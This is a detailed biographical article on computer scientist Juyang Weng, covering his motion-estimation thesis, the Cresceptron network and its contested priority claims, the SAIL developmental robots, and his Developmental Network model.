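# Juyang Weng: his career from Illinois to Michigan State and the Brain-Mind Institute

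## Education and early work in computer vision, to 1992

Juyang (John) Weng is a Chinese-American computer scientist, born in Shanghai in 1957. He taught at Michigan State University from 1992 to 2021 and now heads the Brain-Mind Institute and the company GENISAMA, both of which he founded. He worked first on measuring motion in images, then on robots that learn as children do, and later on a network model of the brain that he says can support machine consciousness. People discuss him partly because of Cresceptron, his early image-recognition network, and partly because he accuses mainstream deep-learning researchers of misconduct, including copying Cresceptron.

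Weng earned a bachelor's degree in computer science from Fudan University in Shanghai in 1982, then attended the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign. His curriculum vitae (Weng, 2025) lists Narendra Ahuja as the adviser for his master's degree (1985), and Thomas S. Huang and Ahuja as joint advisers for his doctorate, which he dates to January 1989. The university's record of his thesis, *Motion and structure from image sequences* (1989), lists Huang as chair of the doctoral committee. Weng worked as a research assistant at the university's Coordinated Science Laboratory throughout his time at Illinois, except for the summer of 1987, which he spent at IBM's Los Angeles Scientific Center.

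Huang was already a senior figure. He had taught at MIT and Purdue before coming to Illinois in 1980, and by 1989 he had published ten books and more than 200 papers. With Roger Tsai, he had published one of the two standard solutions to the problem that Weng took up. Ahuja had come to Illinois in 1979, directly after his doctorate at Maryland. He won a Presidential Young Investigator Award in 1984 and was programme chair of the 1987 IEEE Workshop on Computer Vision.

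After his doctorate, Weng spent about twenty months in Montreal as a researcher at the Computer Science Research Institute of Montreal (CRIM) and the École Polytechnique. He returned to Illinois in October 1990 as a visiting assistant research professor at the Beckman Institute and stayed until he joined Michigan State in August 1992. These dates come from his CV, where he also writes that he has studied psychology and neuroscience since 1991, about when his research changed direction.

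### Motion and structure from two views

Weng's thesis was on structure from motion. The problem is to work out, using only two photographs of a rigid scene taken from different places, how the camera moved between them and where the objects in the scene are in three dimensions.

The first job is matching: deciding which spot in the second image shows the same physical point as a given spot in the first. The rest is geometry. Put the camera at the origin, looking along the z axis, with a focal length of 1. A point at (X, Y, Z) then appears in the image at x = (X/Z, Y/Z, 1). Between the two photographs the point moves, relative to the camera, by a rotation R followed by a translation T. If z and z' are its depths before and after, and x and x' its two image positions, then

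z'x' = zRx + T.

The depths are unknown, so the trick is to get rid of them. Take the cross product of both sides with T. The last term disappears, because T × T = 0, and what remains is z'(T × x') = z(T × Rx). Now take the dot product with x'. The left side vanishes, since T × x' is perpendicular to x', and the depth z on the right is positive, so it divides out. Writing the operation "cross product with T" as a 3-by-3 matrix [T]× gives

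x'ᵀEx = 0, where E = [T]×R.

Suppose, for example, that nothing rotates, so R is the identity matrix I, and that T = (1, 0, 0). The point (2, 1, 4) projects to x = (0.5, 0.25, 1). After the move it sits at (3, 1, 4) and projects to x' = (0.75, 0.25, 1). E has the rows (0, 0, 0), (0, 0, −1) and (0, 1, 0), so Ex = (0, −1, 0.25). The dot product with x' is 0.75 × 0 − 0.25 × 1 + 1 × 0.25 = 0, as the constraint requires. If a matching error put x' at height 0.30 instead of 0.25, the result would be −0.05. A purely horizontal error would leave the result at zero, because with this motion the constraint fixes only the height. Dividing the translation of 1 by the horizontal shift of 0.25 gives the point's depth, 4.

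In practice E is the unknown. It has nine entries, but only eight are free, because multiplying all of them by the same number leaves the equation true. Each match gives one linear equation in those entries, so eight suitably arranged matches are enough to find E with linear algebra. The rotation R and the direction of T can then be calculated from E, and the depths from R and T's direction.

Matching cannot recover absolute size, however many points are used. If everything in the example is doubled, so that the point is at (4, 2, 8) and T is (2, 0, 0), the two image positions do not change. A half-size model of a street, filmed with half the camera movement, produces the same pictures as the street itself. The method therefore gives depths only as multiples of the distance the camera moved.

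Christopher Longuet-Higgins in 1981 and Tsai and Huang in 1984 had independently found linear solutions of this kind. These were fast and needed no starting guess, but they assumed perfect data, and real image positions always contain some error, if only because pixels limit their precision. In *Motion and Structure from Two Perspective Views* (1989), Weng, Huang and Ahuja set out to make the approach hold up under noise. A rigid motion seen by one camera has five recoverable unknowns (three for the rotation, two for the direction of travel), while E has eight, and there are usually far more than eight matches. They used this redundancy to reduce the effect of noise. Their algorithm finds the E that comes closest to satisfying all the equations, then the translation direction that best fits E, then the valid rotation matrix nearest to the data. It chooses plus or minus signs by summing over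 several points, so it doesn't need to compute and discard three false solutions as the older methods did.

The second addition was an estimate of the error in the answer. Finding the best E means finding the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, λ₁, of a matrix built from the matches. Weng and his advisers worked out, to first order, how far that eigenvector moves when the image positions are slightly off. The formula contains the factors 1/(λ₁ − λ₂), 1/(λ₁ − λ₃) and so on. If the second-smallest eigenvalue is close to the smallest, a tiny error in the images changes the solution greatly, and the estimated error is correspondingly large. The same calculation therefore also detects arrangements of points that cannot give a reliable answer.

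They tested all this mostly in simulation, using random points whose image positions they rounded to a 256 × 256 grid. They compared the new algorithm with a composite of the Longuet-Higgins and Tsai–Huang methods, using twelve matches, a rotation of 8° and 21 directions of translation, and averaged 100 random trials for each direction. The new algorithm had clearly smaller errors. Some of the difference came from special cases missing from the older derivation, which made the composite fail at two of the 21 directions even on perfect data.

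The error estimates were rougher. Over 20 trials, they missed the actual error by about half its size on average, and they did worse with the minimum of eight matches. They were still useful for spotting a bad solution. In the simulations, adding a few matches beyond eight cut the errors sharply, while halving the image resolution roughly doubled them. Moving the camera forward gave steadier results than moving it sideways, because sideways movement changes the image in much the same way as rotating the camera.

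The real-world evidence was more limited and came from one pair of photographs of the laboratory. An automatic matcher supplied 169 matches. When Weng and colleagues projected their reconstructed scene back into the images, the typical discrepancy was about 0.84 of a pixel. They had not measured the camera's true movement, so they could check only that the reconstruction agreed with the matches, not that it was correct. The motion they recovered was also almost straight ahead, which by their own analysis is the easy case.

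The thesis went further, using the linear answer as a starting guess and refining it by iterative optimisation. Weng reported that the errors essentially reached the Cramér–Rao bound, the theoretical minimum error for any unbiased estimate from the same data, and that the discrepancy on real scenes fell to about half a pixel. He also found that processing all the data together generally worked better than updating the estimate one measurement at a time. Papers on flat scenes and on matching lines instead of points followed in the early 1990s and are listed in a project summary on Michigan State University's site, *Motion and Structure Estimation From Monocular Images*. In 1993, Weng, Huang and Ahuja collected the work in a 444-page Springer book, *Motion and Structure from Image Sequences*.

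### Cresceptron

The work described so far relied on geometry that people derived by hand. At the Beckman Institute, the same three men tried a different approach, a system that would use examples to build its own method of recognising objects.

A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, and passes the sum through a function that levels off at a low and a high value, so the unit is more or less off or on. The units are arranged in layers, each feeding the next, and a "deep" network has many layers. The network learns by changing its weights. The dominant method, backpropagation, compares the network's output with the desired output and sends the error back through the layers, correcting every weight a little. Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist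 Donald Hebb, adjusts each weight using only the activity of the two units it connects, with no error signal. In the simplest version, the weight between units with activities a and b grows by a small multiple of a × b.

Weng, Ahuja and Huang began *Cresceptron* (1992) by criticizing the shallow, backpropagation-trained networks then in common use. They argued that such networks could settle on poor solutions and might need retraining from scratch to learn a new object. They also argued for deeper networks. A three-layer network can represent any logical combination of its inputs, but only as a flat list of cases. Their example takes 4n − 1 logical operations when nested and n × 2ⁿ separate terms when flattened. For n = 10, that is 39 operations against 10,240 terms. They argued that objects are nested in the same way, with edges making up lines, lines making up parts and parts making up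 wholes, so a network with many levels should need far fewer units and could reuse the same part in many objects.

Cresceptron (from the Latin *cresco*, to grow) starts with no neurons. A person outlines an object in an image. The system shrinks that area to a 64 × 64 patch and extracts edges in eight directions, which it passes to the first of seven modules. Within a module, each kind of neuron has its own "neural plane", a grid recording where in the patch that neuron responds. Because the same neuron is used at every position, the system can recognise a feature in one place after learning it in another.

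At each level, Cresceptron checks whether any existing neuron represents the active pattern. The pattern counts as new if no neuron responds, or if those that respond connect to only some of the active planes, since the pattern must then be more complex than anything they represent. For each new pattern, the system creates a neuron and copies the active inputs into its connections. If the whole object is still unrecognised at the top level, the system adds a final node there with a label. Growth should slow as the network accumulates shared features, and when memory runs out the system deletes nodes it rarely uses.

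Copying activity into weights is Hebbian in the broad sense, since it depends on local activity and sends no error back, though it happens in one step instead of gradually. Weng and colleagues called the method unsupervised, which fairly describes the inner layers, but a person still supplied the outline and the label.

Recognition then alternates between matching and pooling. A neuron's stored template must match within a small window around a position. The network then merges each 2 × 2 block of positions into one unit, which activates if the template matched at any of the four. A feature can therefore shift slightly without being lost. Strict matching has to come first because pooling without it would let a diagonal line pass for a vertical one. Because each module halves the resolution, the tolerance is about a pixel at the bottom and large at the top. To separate a recognised object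 from its background, the system traces the active paths back down from the top node, marks the image edges that contributed, and closes them into a region.

Much of this design came from the Neocognitron, which Kunihiko Fukushima introduced in 1979. On his project page, *Cresceptron*, hosted by Michigan State University, Weng credits it for three of his main ideas, which are convolution (applying the same feature detector at every position), layers in pairs, and a field of view that widens from layer to layer. The 1992 paper stressed automation as the difference. Citing a 1983 version of the Neocognitron, Weng and his co-authors wrote that its designer chose the features and wired the connections, then revised both by trial and error. An outside history, Schmidhuber's *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), records that Fukushima used local unsupervised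 learning rules, so learning without error signals was not new. Cresceptron's contribution was more likely a network of this type that grew its own structure from nothing.

In the first experiments, Weng and colleagues trained the system on a few dozen images captured from live television, and it grew 1,367 output nodes and about 73,000 connections. It told different objects apart and recognised the human figures it had learned, even when some were slightly rescaled or moved. They reported no error rate and no results on a separate set of test images, so the paper is best read as a demonstration that the mechanism works. They wrote that a larger trial with proper statistics was under way.

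In a more ambitious follow-up, *Learning Recognition and Segmentation of 3-D Objects from 2-D Images*, Weng, Ahuja and Huang (1993) applied the system to photographs of natural scenes with cluttered backgrounds. In a journal version, Ahuja, Weng and Huang (1997) had it learn faces and other objects from broadcast television and later find similar, possibly distorted, views of them.

### How far the priority claims hold

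In his CV, Weng calls Cresceptron "the first deep learning network for natural 3D scenes" and says that he invented max-pooling. His project page lists seven firsts for the system. *A Short Technical Biography*, also on his Michigan State University pages, claims only that Cresceptron "appears to be" the first visual learning program for general objects against natural, cluttered backgrounds.

Cresceptron was neither the first deep network nor the first convolutional one. Schmidhuber (2014), in *Deep Learning in Neural Networks*, a survey that traces who did what first, dates learning networks with many layers to 1965 at the latest. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018) identifies the Neocognitron as the first convolutional network, and by 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues were training such networks with backpropagation.

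The claim therefore depends on the qualifier "natural 3D scenes", which does mark a real difference. The Neocognitron, as Weng describes it, handled single characters on a plain background, whereas Cresceptron had to both find and name objects in television frames. But Schmidhuber, in his section on Cresceptron, credits its pooling and adaptive structure and does not mention a first in natural scenes. Other groups also had similar aims. *Neural Network Architectures for General Image Recognition* (Harvey, DiCaprio and Heinemann, 1992), an MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, was published in July 1992, a month after the Cresceptron conference paper. The narrow claim may well be right, but it rests mainly on Weng's word. One of the seven firsts, learning without human feature selection "for large data", is harder to credit as worded because the network was trained on a few dozen images.

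Max-pooling matters more because it became so widely used. It divides a grid of responses into small blocks and keeps only the largest value in each. *The Power of Max Pooling Layer* (Šíma and Cabessa, 2025) describes it as one of the two main kinds of pooling in convolutional networks, along with averaging. Schmidhuber attributes it to the 1992 Cresceptron, which is strong support because he has no stake in Weng's reputation. A 2018 thesis, *Neural Networks Regularization Through Representation Learning*, also says that Cresceptron introduced max-pooling layers "for the first time", but its wording is so close to Schmidhuber's that it is hardly independent evidence.

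The claim has two problems. First, Yamaguchi and colleagues had already used max-pooling in 1990, in time-delay neural networks, which slide the same connections along a signal in time. Second, the 1992 Cresceptron paper describes a logical OR rather than a maximum, with the merged unit switching on if any of its four inputs is on. The two operations are equivalent when every response is either fully off or fully on, but they differ when responses are graded. Given 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, a maximum passes on 0.4, while an OR needs a rule for which values count as on. Fukushima's pooling cells already behaved rather like an OR, becoming active when at least one of their inputs was active, although he computed their response from a weighted sum.

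Weng, Ahuja and Huang have a good claim to have brought max-pooling to networks for two-dimensional images, and 1993 is a safer date for that than 1992. "Invented max-pooling" is too strong, and the credit belongs to all three, though the CV names only Weng.

The networks that later made max-pooling famous were trained with backpropagation, which Cresceptron's designers had rejected. According to Schmidhuber, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato and colleagues were the first to apply backpropagation to networks that alternate convolution with max-pooling, in 2007, and this combination became central to the systems that won image-recognition competitions.

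## Michigan State and the robots that learned like children, 1992 to 2005

Weng joined Michigan State University as an assistant professor in August 1992. According to his CV, he became an associate professor in July 1998 and a full professor in July 2003. He won a Research Initiation Award from the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1994 and his engineering college's Withrow Distinguished Scholar Award in 1998. From August 1999 to May 2000 he was a visiting associate professor at the MIT Media Laboratory. His host was Alex Pentland, who had helped develop the kind of statistical image analysis Weng was by then using.

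### From geometric models to SHOSLIF

Weng's thesis had relied on geometry that people worked out in advance, but at Michigan State he came to think this approach could not handle ordinary surroundings. In *Visual Learning with Navigation as an Example*, Weng and Chen (2000) explained why, using the example of a vehicle that follows a road. A programmer can describe a straight single-lane road as two lines in the image and a gentle bend as two curves, but shadows, snow and extra lanes need their own models. The vehicle also needs one program to choose between the models and another to detect when none fits. The second program has to handle virtually any scene, which was the original problem. Weng and Chen thought everyday traffic might require tens of thousands of models. They accepted that hand-built models need less computation, are easier to understand and are efficient in predictable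 settings.

Their alternative was SHOSLIF (Self-organizing Hierarchical Optimal Subspace Learning and Inference Framework), which Weng's group worked on from about 1993 to 2000. It relies on stored examples instead of a model of the scene. Each example pairs a camera image with the steering command a person gave at that moment. For a new image, the program looks for the most similar stored image and reuses its command. An image of 30 × 40 pixels is a list of 1,200 numbers, or a point in 1,200-dimensional space, and the most similar image is the nearest point.

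Comparing a new image with all n stored images takes time proportional to n, which soon becomes too slow for a moving robot. SHOSLIF therefore arranges the examples in a tree. A plane divides the space in two, and further planes divide each half until all the examples in a group have practically the same command. The program takes a new image down the tree, choosing the branch whose centre is closer at each level. A balanced tree needs about 10 levels for a thousand examples and about 20 for a million. Doubling the number of examples adds one level, so lookup time grows as log n. The best match can lie just across a boundary, so the program follows several promising branches and averages the commands at their ends, giving closer examples more weight.

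The tree is only as good as its cuts. One option is to cut across the direction in which the images vary most, but that variation may have nothing to do with steering. Suppose two numbers described each image. The first is the strength of the reflections on a waxed floor, which varies from −10 to 10. The second is the position of the corridor's end, which is near −1 when the robot should turn left and near +1 when it should turn right. The images vary most in their reflections, and a cut there leaves left and right turns mixed on both sides. SHOSLIF can instead use linear discriminant analysis, a standard statistical method. A person first sorts the examples into classes by the command they call for, and the program then finds the direction w that maximises

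wᵀBw / wᵀWw,

where B measures how far apart the classes are and W measures the spread within each class. In the example, w points along the position of the corridor's end, and a single cut separates the turns. Nobody has to tell the program to look for edges or doors.

Weng and Shaoyun Chen tested SHOSLIF on ROME, a wheeled robot with one video camera and no range sensors, on the third floor of the university's Engineering Building. Chen had been Weng's doctoral student, and his 1998 dissertation, *Learning-Based Vision and Its Application to Autonomous Indoor Navigation*, was on the same problem. A person steered ROME with a joystick, and the program stored an image only if its own command differed from the person's by more than a set tolerance. After storing 272 examples, ROME could drive itself round a loop of corridors in about 20 minutes, processing six images a second. It moved at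 only 4 to 5 centimetres per second, so the loop was roughly 50 to 60 metres long. Weng and Chen reported dozens of flawless runs with people walking past. ROME once roamed for more than five hours, until its batteries ran low.

Weng and Chen also compared SHOSLIF with other methods. On high-dimensional image data, three standard decision-tree programs had error rates of 41%, 41% and 56%, while the newest version of SHOSLIF made no errors. They acknowledged that those programs were not designed for images. For navigation, they trained 100 neural networks from random starting points and picked the best, which still did worse than SHOSLIF. Weng would later call it misconduct to report only the best of several trained systems, though here the choice favoured the rival method.

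ROME's success depended on some hand-designed help. Different corridors can look almost the same just before a turn, and an earlier version completed only about a quarter of the loop. The successful version kept track of which type of corridor it was in, and at ambiguous points it looked at only part of the image. The trainer had defined the corridor types, and someone had specified which part of the image to use. Weng and Chen wrote that this work would overwhelm people as the number of environments grew, and that the machine needed to create such internal categories for itself.

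### The case for autonomous mental development

Weng had been arguing for machines of this kind since a 1996 technical report, *The Living Machine Initiative*. The best-known statement of the idea is *Autonomous Mental Development by Robots and Animals*, a two-page policy article published in *Science* on 26 January 2001. Weng wrote it with James McClelland of Carnegie Mellon's Center for the Neural Basis of Cognition; Pentland; Olaf Sporns and Esther Thelen of Indiana University's psychology department; Ida Stockman of Michigan State's audiology and speech department; and Mriganka Sur of MIT's brain and cognitive sciences department.

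The article contrasts two ways of building a robot. Usually, an engineer starts with a task, designs a representation of it and writes a program around that representation. If the machine learns, it only adjusts settings within the engineer's design. In the developmental approach, the engineer designs a body suited to an environment, such as land or water, and writes a program without knowing what tasks the robot will have to do. The robot starts running the program at "birth", and people then raise it by interacting with it.

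In *Developmental Robots* (2002), Weng and Zhang used symbols to distinguish developmental machines from conventional ones. A human designer H normally builds a machine for a set of living conditions E and a task T, so A = H(E, T). A developmental machine at birth is A(0) = H(E), because the designer doesn't know the task. A programmer who knows that a robot will navigate a city might set up a list of nodes to represent locations. Without knowing the task, the programmer can't do this, and the robot has to form whatever representations it needs from its sensors and actions. After birth, teachers may not edit the robot's internals and can influence it only through its sensors and effectors, much as a parent teaches a child without access to the child's brain.

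Weng and his co-authors intended the machine to start with an innate developmental program and any reflexes the designer added, so it would not be a blank slate. Weng and Yilu Zhang also wanted the robot to sense and act on some of its own internal processes, as people do when they shift their attention without moving. They called this "self-aware and self-effecting", years before Weng wrote about machine consciousness.

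In *Science*, Weng and colleagues gave two main reasons for thinking development necessary, the first from neuroscience. Researchers, including Sur, had rerouted the optic nerves of young ferrets into the auditory pathway. The auditory cortex gradually took on the kind of organisation normally found in the visual cortex, and the ferrets learned to do visual tasks with it. Even in adult monkeys, training could change which fingers a brain cell responded to. Weng and colleagues inferred that general principles of development shape the cortex, whatever kind of signal it receives.

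The second reason was practical. The light reaching a camera pixel depends on the lamps, the object's shape and surface, the viewing angle and the camera. To account for all of this, a programmer has to understand a large part of the world, whereas a developmental program only needs rules for extracting statistical regularities from its input. Those rules should be simpler than the world, so the general problem might be easier to solve than the specific ones.

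The ferret experiments support the idea that cortex is flexible, but they don't show how much structure evolution has already built in, or that engineers could find a short program with the same abilities. Weng and colleagues were also too pessimistic about the alternatives. They wrote that learning from "spoon-fed", human-edited data was not powerful enough to produce adult abilities such as vision, speech and language. Systems trained on large collections of data have since become very capable in all three, mostly without bodies or in-person teachers.

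### SAIL and Dav

SAIL (Self-organizing, Autonomous, Incremental Learner), a human-sized robot built at Michigan State, was Weng's main test of the developmental approach. It had wheels, a six-jointed arm, a turning neck, two movable cameras and a wireless microphone. People could guide it through its 28 touch sensors and four pressure sensors. Its program ran on an ordinary PC with two processors and 512 megabytes of memory.

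Wey-Shiuan Hwang worked with Weng on the learning method, Incremental Hierarchical Discriminant Regression (IHDR). Like SHOSLIF, it searches a tree from coarse to fine. The main advance was that people no longer had to sort the commands into classes. IHDR groups similar actions itself, treats the groups as classes, and looks for the image features that best separate them. It also updates the tree as each new image arrives.

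*From Neural Networks to the Brain* (Weng and Hwang, 2006) describes at length an experiment in which a teacher taught SAIL to navigate corridors by pushing it along them. Force sensors measured the push, and each wheel turned at a speed proportional to the force on its side. About ten times a second, the program linked images from the two cameras to the resulting heading, skipping images too similar to ones it had already learned. According to Weng and Zhang, the teacher started letting go after four trips and then pushed only where the robot needed help, and about ten trips were enough.

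After ten laps of the second floor, SAIL could drive round it alone, with occasional mistakes at five places with wall-height windows. Its cameras had a fixed exposure, so daylight saturated them there. ROME, whose camera had automatic exposure, had not made mistakes at those places. The teacher then took SAIL to the third floor and also began training it by pressing a "good" or "bad" button as it drove. In a simulation of this kind of training, the number of button presses the robot needed fell over ten laps.

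Weng and Hwang measured accuracy on recordings because nobody could say exactly what the right heading was at each moment of a live run. They trained the tree on 3,533 pairs of camera images and tested it on another 3,386. The error was reasonably low after one pass through the training data and fell further with repetition. The training and test images came from the same recorded experience, so the test covered new views of a familiar place and doesn't show how SAIL would have done in an unfamiliar building.

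The same program then learned other tasks without anyone rewriting it, which matters more for the developmental argument. SAIL learned to find an object in view, turn its cameras and arm towards it, and reach forward. The teacher placed an object in front of the robot and pressed sensors to make the right movements, and SAIL later repeated them when it saw the object in a different position. People had still narrowed the problem considerably. The cameras had three sideways actions (left, right and stop), and the teacher decided what counted as an object of interest.

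Yilu Zhang worked on SAIL's hearing and its ability to combine skills. A trainer spoke a command and then pressed a sensor to make the robot perform the matching action. After 15 to 30 minutes with one trainer, SAIL followed commands correctly about 90% of the time. Results for the 15 commands ranged from 80% for closing the hand to 100% for looking in any of four directions. The trainer gave each arm and eye command only ten times, so one mistake changed a score by ten percentage points. SAIL also learned to perform a series of familiar arm movements in response to one new command.

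Dav, SAIL's more ambitious successor, was a humanoid on a wheeled base, with 43 independently movable joints or axes and all its computers on board. Weng's group was still developing it in 2002. Shuqing Zeng and Weng wrote the 2005 paper on its control architecture, and in 2007 they published a method that learned to avoid obstacles using a range finder. Detailed results are much scarcer for Dav than for SAIL, which the group used for most of its demonstrations.

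### What the press reported

The *Science* article received wide coverage. The day before the article's official date, the BBC published Noble's (2001) *Time for real intelligence?*, which described the proposal for machines that people could raise like children. Weng's CV lists a Knight Ridder story that about 30 American newspapers carried that August, and a Discovery Channel crew filmed both robots in 2003. *ROBOT*, a news story circulated by email in 2001, gave the 90% figure for spoken commands after 15 minutes of training and attributed it to Weng. Zacks reported in *Teachable Robots*, a 2003 demonstration piece for *Technology Review*, that SAIL could navigate, identify and sort objects, and handle "even some speech".

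These stories reported real abilities, but they relied heavily on what Weng told and showed the reporters. "Some speech" meant a short list of commands from a trainer whose voice was familiar to the robot. The *Technology Review* piece described the developmental program as giving the robot "curiosity". Weng's student Xiao Huang was working on a system in which SAIL got used to sights it had seen before and responded to reward, which is a very limited form of curiosity.

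SAIL never came close to the open-ended development that the theory called for. A teacher chose its tasks and usually taught them one at a time, and the published skills were ones that infants acquire early. Weng and Hwang said that the aim was to show feasibility "for an early-age robot" and that more objects would require a longer "life". They were optimistic about scaling, and calculated that searching a tree as large as a human brain's memory, which they put at 10¹⁴ bytes, would need a computer only twice as fast as searching one of 10⁷ bytes, since log 10¹⁴ is twice log 10⁷. The calculation is correct for lookup time, but it doesn't account for how long people would have to spend teaching the robot enough to fill the memory, or whether the nearest stored experience would still be a good guide in an unfamiliar situation.

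### Building a research community

Weng and Stockman also chaired a Workshop on Development and Learning at Michigan State on 5–7 April 2000, funded by NSF and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). About 30 researchers from neuroscience, psychology, robotics and machine intelligence attended. Afterwards, the seven people who would later write the *Science* article sent the agencies a white paper, *Computational Autonomous Mental Development* (Weng, McClelland and colleagues, 2000), asking for a new funding initiative. The article repeated the request, so it was partly an attempt to win support for a field that its authors wanted to create.

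The next meeting, at MIT in June 2002, was called the second International Conference on Development and Learning (ICDL), counting the workshop as the first. Weng was programme co-chair with Sur and Jeff Elman, a cognitive scientist at the University of California, San Diego. He advertised it in Weng (2002), *A new conference dedicated to computational autonomous mental development*, as the "first(?)" regular conference on its subject. The question mark was warranted because a separate series of workshops on epigenetic robotics, another name for much the same research, was already under way. The two series were meeting jointly by 2011. Weng chaired ICDL's governing board from 2005.

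In February 2004 the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society set up a technical committee on autonomous mental development, with Weng as its founding chair. He started its newsletter that April and handed over the chair in 2006 to Brian Scassellati of Yale. Weng also founded the *International Journal of Humanoid Robotics* with Ming Xie and Giulio Sandini. His home page dates its first issue to April 2004. Two of his main papers on developmental robots appeared there in 2004 and 2005.

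Weng was one of several founders of developmental robotics. Darwin V, a robot from the Neurosciences Institute in San Diego that Sporns had helped to build, appeared at about the same time as SAIL and learned to recognise objects by interacting with them. Rodney Brooks's group at MIT, Giorgio Metta and Sandini in Genoa, and Minoru Asada in Osaka also took ideas from infant development. Weng and Hwang mentioned earlier computer simulations of child learning. Weng stood out for insisting that the programmer should not know the tasks in advance, and for doing so much to bring roboticists and brain scientists together. Researchers outside his group have cited the *Science* article as a source for the whole approach.

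The IEEE used Weng's name for the field when it launched *Transactions on Autonomous Mental Development* in 2009, with Zhengyou Zhang of Microsoft Research as editor-in-chief, but later renamed the journal *Transactions on Cognitive and Developmental Systems*.

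## Developmental Networks, the Brain-Mind Institute and GENISAMA, from 2005

SAIL stored its experience in a search tree. From about 2005, Weng worked on replacing the tree with a network of simulated neurons modelled on the brain. His biography on the Michigan State University site dates the new model, the Developmental Network (DN), to 2010. He spent August 2006 to May 2007 at MIT's Department of Brain and Cognitive Sciences, hosted by Mriganka Sur, whose research on rewired ferrets had supplied a main argument for the *Science* article. Weng's CV also lists a visiting professorship at Fudan, his first university, from March 2004 to March 2014, and his election as an IEEE Fellow in January 2009.

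### How a Developmental Network learns

A DN has three areas. The sensory area X holds the current input, such as the pixels of an image. The motor area Z holds the machine's current action or state. The hidden area Y connects X and Z. A teacher can impose a pattern on Z, for instance by making a robot turn left, but under Weng's usual rule for developmental machines, the teacher may not intervene directly in Y.

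Cresceptron went from an image to a label. A DN also uses its own motor state as an input, because the same view can call for different actions depending on what the machine is doing. Each hidden neuron therefore has two sets of weights, b for the sensory pattern x and t for the motor pattern z. In the simplest version, which Weng (2018) set out in *A Model for Auto-Programming for General Purposes*, the neuron's match to the current situation is

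f = t·z + b·x,

with all four vectors scaled to length 1. Each product is 1 if the two patterns point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common, so a perfect match scores 2.

The hidden neurons then compete, and only the best match fires, or the best few in larger versions. The network links the winner to whichever motor neurons the teacher switches on next. The other hidden neurons keep their weights, which protects older memories. If no neuron matches almost perfectly and the network has unused neurons, one of them takes on the new combination.

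The winner updates its weights with a rule that Weng and his student Matthew Luciw published in 2009 as Lobe Component Analysis:

v ← (1 − 1/n)v + (1/n)p,

where v is the neuron's weight vector, p is its scaled input, and n is the number of times it has fired, including this one. (The full rule also multiplies p by the strength of the neuron's response, which is 1 for a single winner.) At the first firing n is 1, so the input simply replaces the random starting weights. If the first input is (1, 0) and the second is (0.8, 0.6), the weights after two firings are (0.9, 0.3), the average of the two. The rule is a form of Hebbian learning.

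### What the Turing-machine theorem establishes

A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed list of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. Take one that tracks whether it has received an even or odd number of ticks. At each step it gets either a tick, which switches the state, or a blank, which doesn't. Let the patterns be (1, 0) for even, (0, 1) for odd, (1, 0) for a tick and (0, 1) for a blank. A DN needs four hidden neurons:

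| Hidden neuron | State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | even | tick | odd |
| B | odd | tick | even |
| C | even | blank | even |
| D | odd | blank | odd |

The teacher shows each case once. When the network is later in the even state and gets a tick, A scores 2, B and C score 1, and D scores 0. A fires and correctly switches on "odd". The network also tolerates some noise. If the tick arrives as (0.9, 0.3), A scores about 1.95 and the next highest, C, scores about 1.32.

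Weng's example combines an even-odd counter with a machine that evaluates expressions such as "true and false", plus two signals for switching between the tasks. Eight states and five inputs make 40 combinations, so 40 hidden neurons are enough. The same matching code handles both tasks, as the developmental approach requires.

A Turing machine, Alan Turing's 1936 model of computation, has a controller that reads a symbol from a tape, writes a symbol, moves along the tape and changes state. Weng (2015), in *Brains as Naturally Emerging Turing Machines*, showed that the controller is equivalent to a finite automaton if the written symbol and the movement are counted as part of the next state. A DN can therefore store the controller of any Turing machine, including a universal one, which can read any program from its tape and run it. The DN makes no errors if the patterns are distinct, there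 is no noise, it has enough neurons and it has seen every transition once.

This result concerns memory. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s that neural networks could simulate Turing machines, but Weng notes that their networks used special encodings and didn't learn. His contribution is a network that learns the table from a teacher's demonstrations, one transition at a time.

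The theorem doesn't cover transitions that the teacher never shows. Suppose the example above had left out the odd state with a blank, so that neuron D didn't exist. B and C would then tie with a score of 1, and both lead to "even". The right answer is "odd", so the network, having stored three cases without learning to count, would be wrong whichever of them won. Weng, Zheng and Wu acknowledge this kind of weakness in the original design, DN-1, in their 2022 patent application, *Developmental Network Two, Its Optimality, and Emergent Turing Machines*. They write that DN-1's exact matching requires exhaustive teaching and makes it poor at transferring what it has learned.

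The other problem is the number of neurons. Weng considers images of 640 × 480 pixels with ten possible values per pixel, and four motor concepts with ten values each. By his formula, the full table has 10³⁰⁷²⁰⁴ entries. He prints 10¹²²⁸⁸⁰⁰, apparently because he multiplied two exponents instead of adding them. No brain or computer could store either number of entries, so a DN stores only situations it has met, and eventually its neurons run out. In *Post-Selections in AI and How to Avoid Them* (2021), Weng accepts that any finite DN in the real world stops being error-free soon after it starts learning.

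From then on, Weng claimed that the network is optimal "in the sense of maximum likelihood". For a given number of neurons and a given history of teaching, its settings give the data it has seen the highest possible probability. Such a network can still make many mistakes. For example, if a coin lands heads on its only toss, the maximum-likelihood estimate is that it always lands heads.

### From Where-What Networks to DN-2

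The first working DNs were the Where-What Networks (WWNs), which find and identify objects against cluttered backgrounds. They have separate motor zones for an object's type and its location. Weng built WWN-1 in 2008 with Zhengping Ji and Danil Prokhorov. It could use a known location to identify an object, or a known type to find one. Luciw worked on WWN-3, which handled several objects at once. Later versions also handled object size and short video clips.

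WWN-6, which Weng developed with Yuekai Wang and Xiaofeng Wu of Fudan, could prune its own connections. Each connection keeps a running average of how much its input differs from its weight, and the network compares this with the average for the whole neuron. By default, a connection at or below the neuron's average keeps its full weight, one at 1.25 times the average keeps half, and one at 1.5 times drops out. A robot on a path sees the path's edge in much the same place each time it makes a given correction, but shadows vary. Pruning should therefore remove the input from shadows and keep the input from the edge.

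Zejia Zheng and Xiang Wu were Weng's main collaborators on DN-2, which uses pruning throughout. Several hidden neurons fire at once, and each learns which others to compete with. Hidden neurons can also take input from one another, so some can represent combinations of simpler features. Regions form during learning, whereas in DN-1 the designer decided how many neurons each region got.

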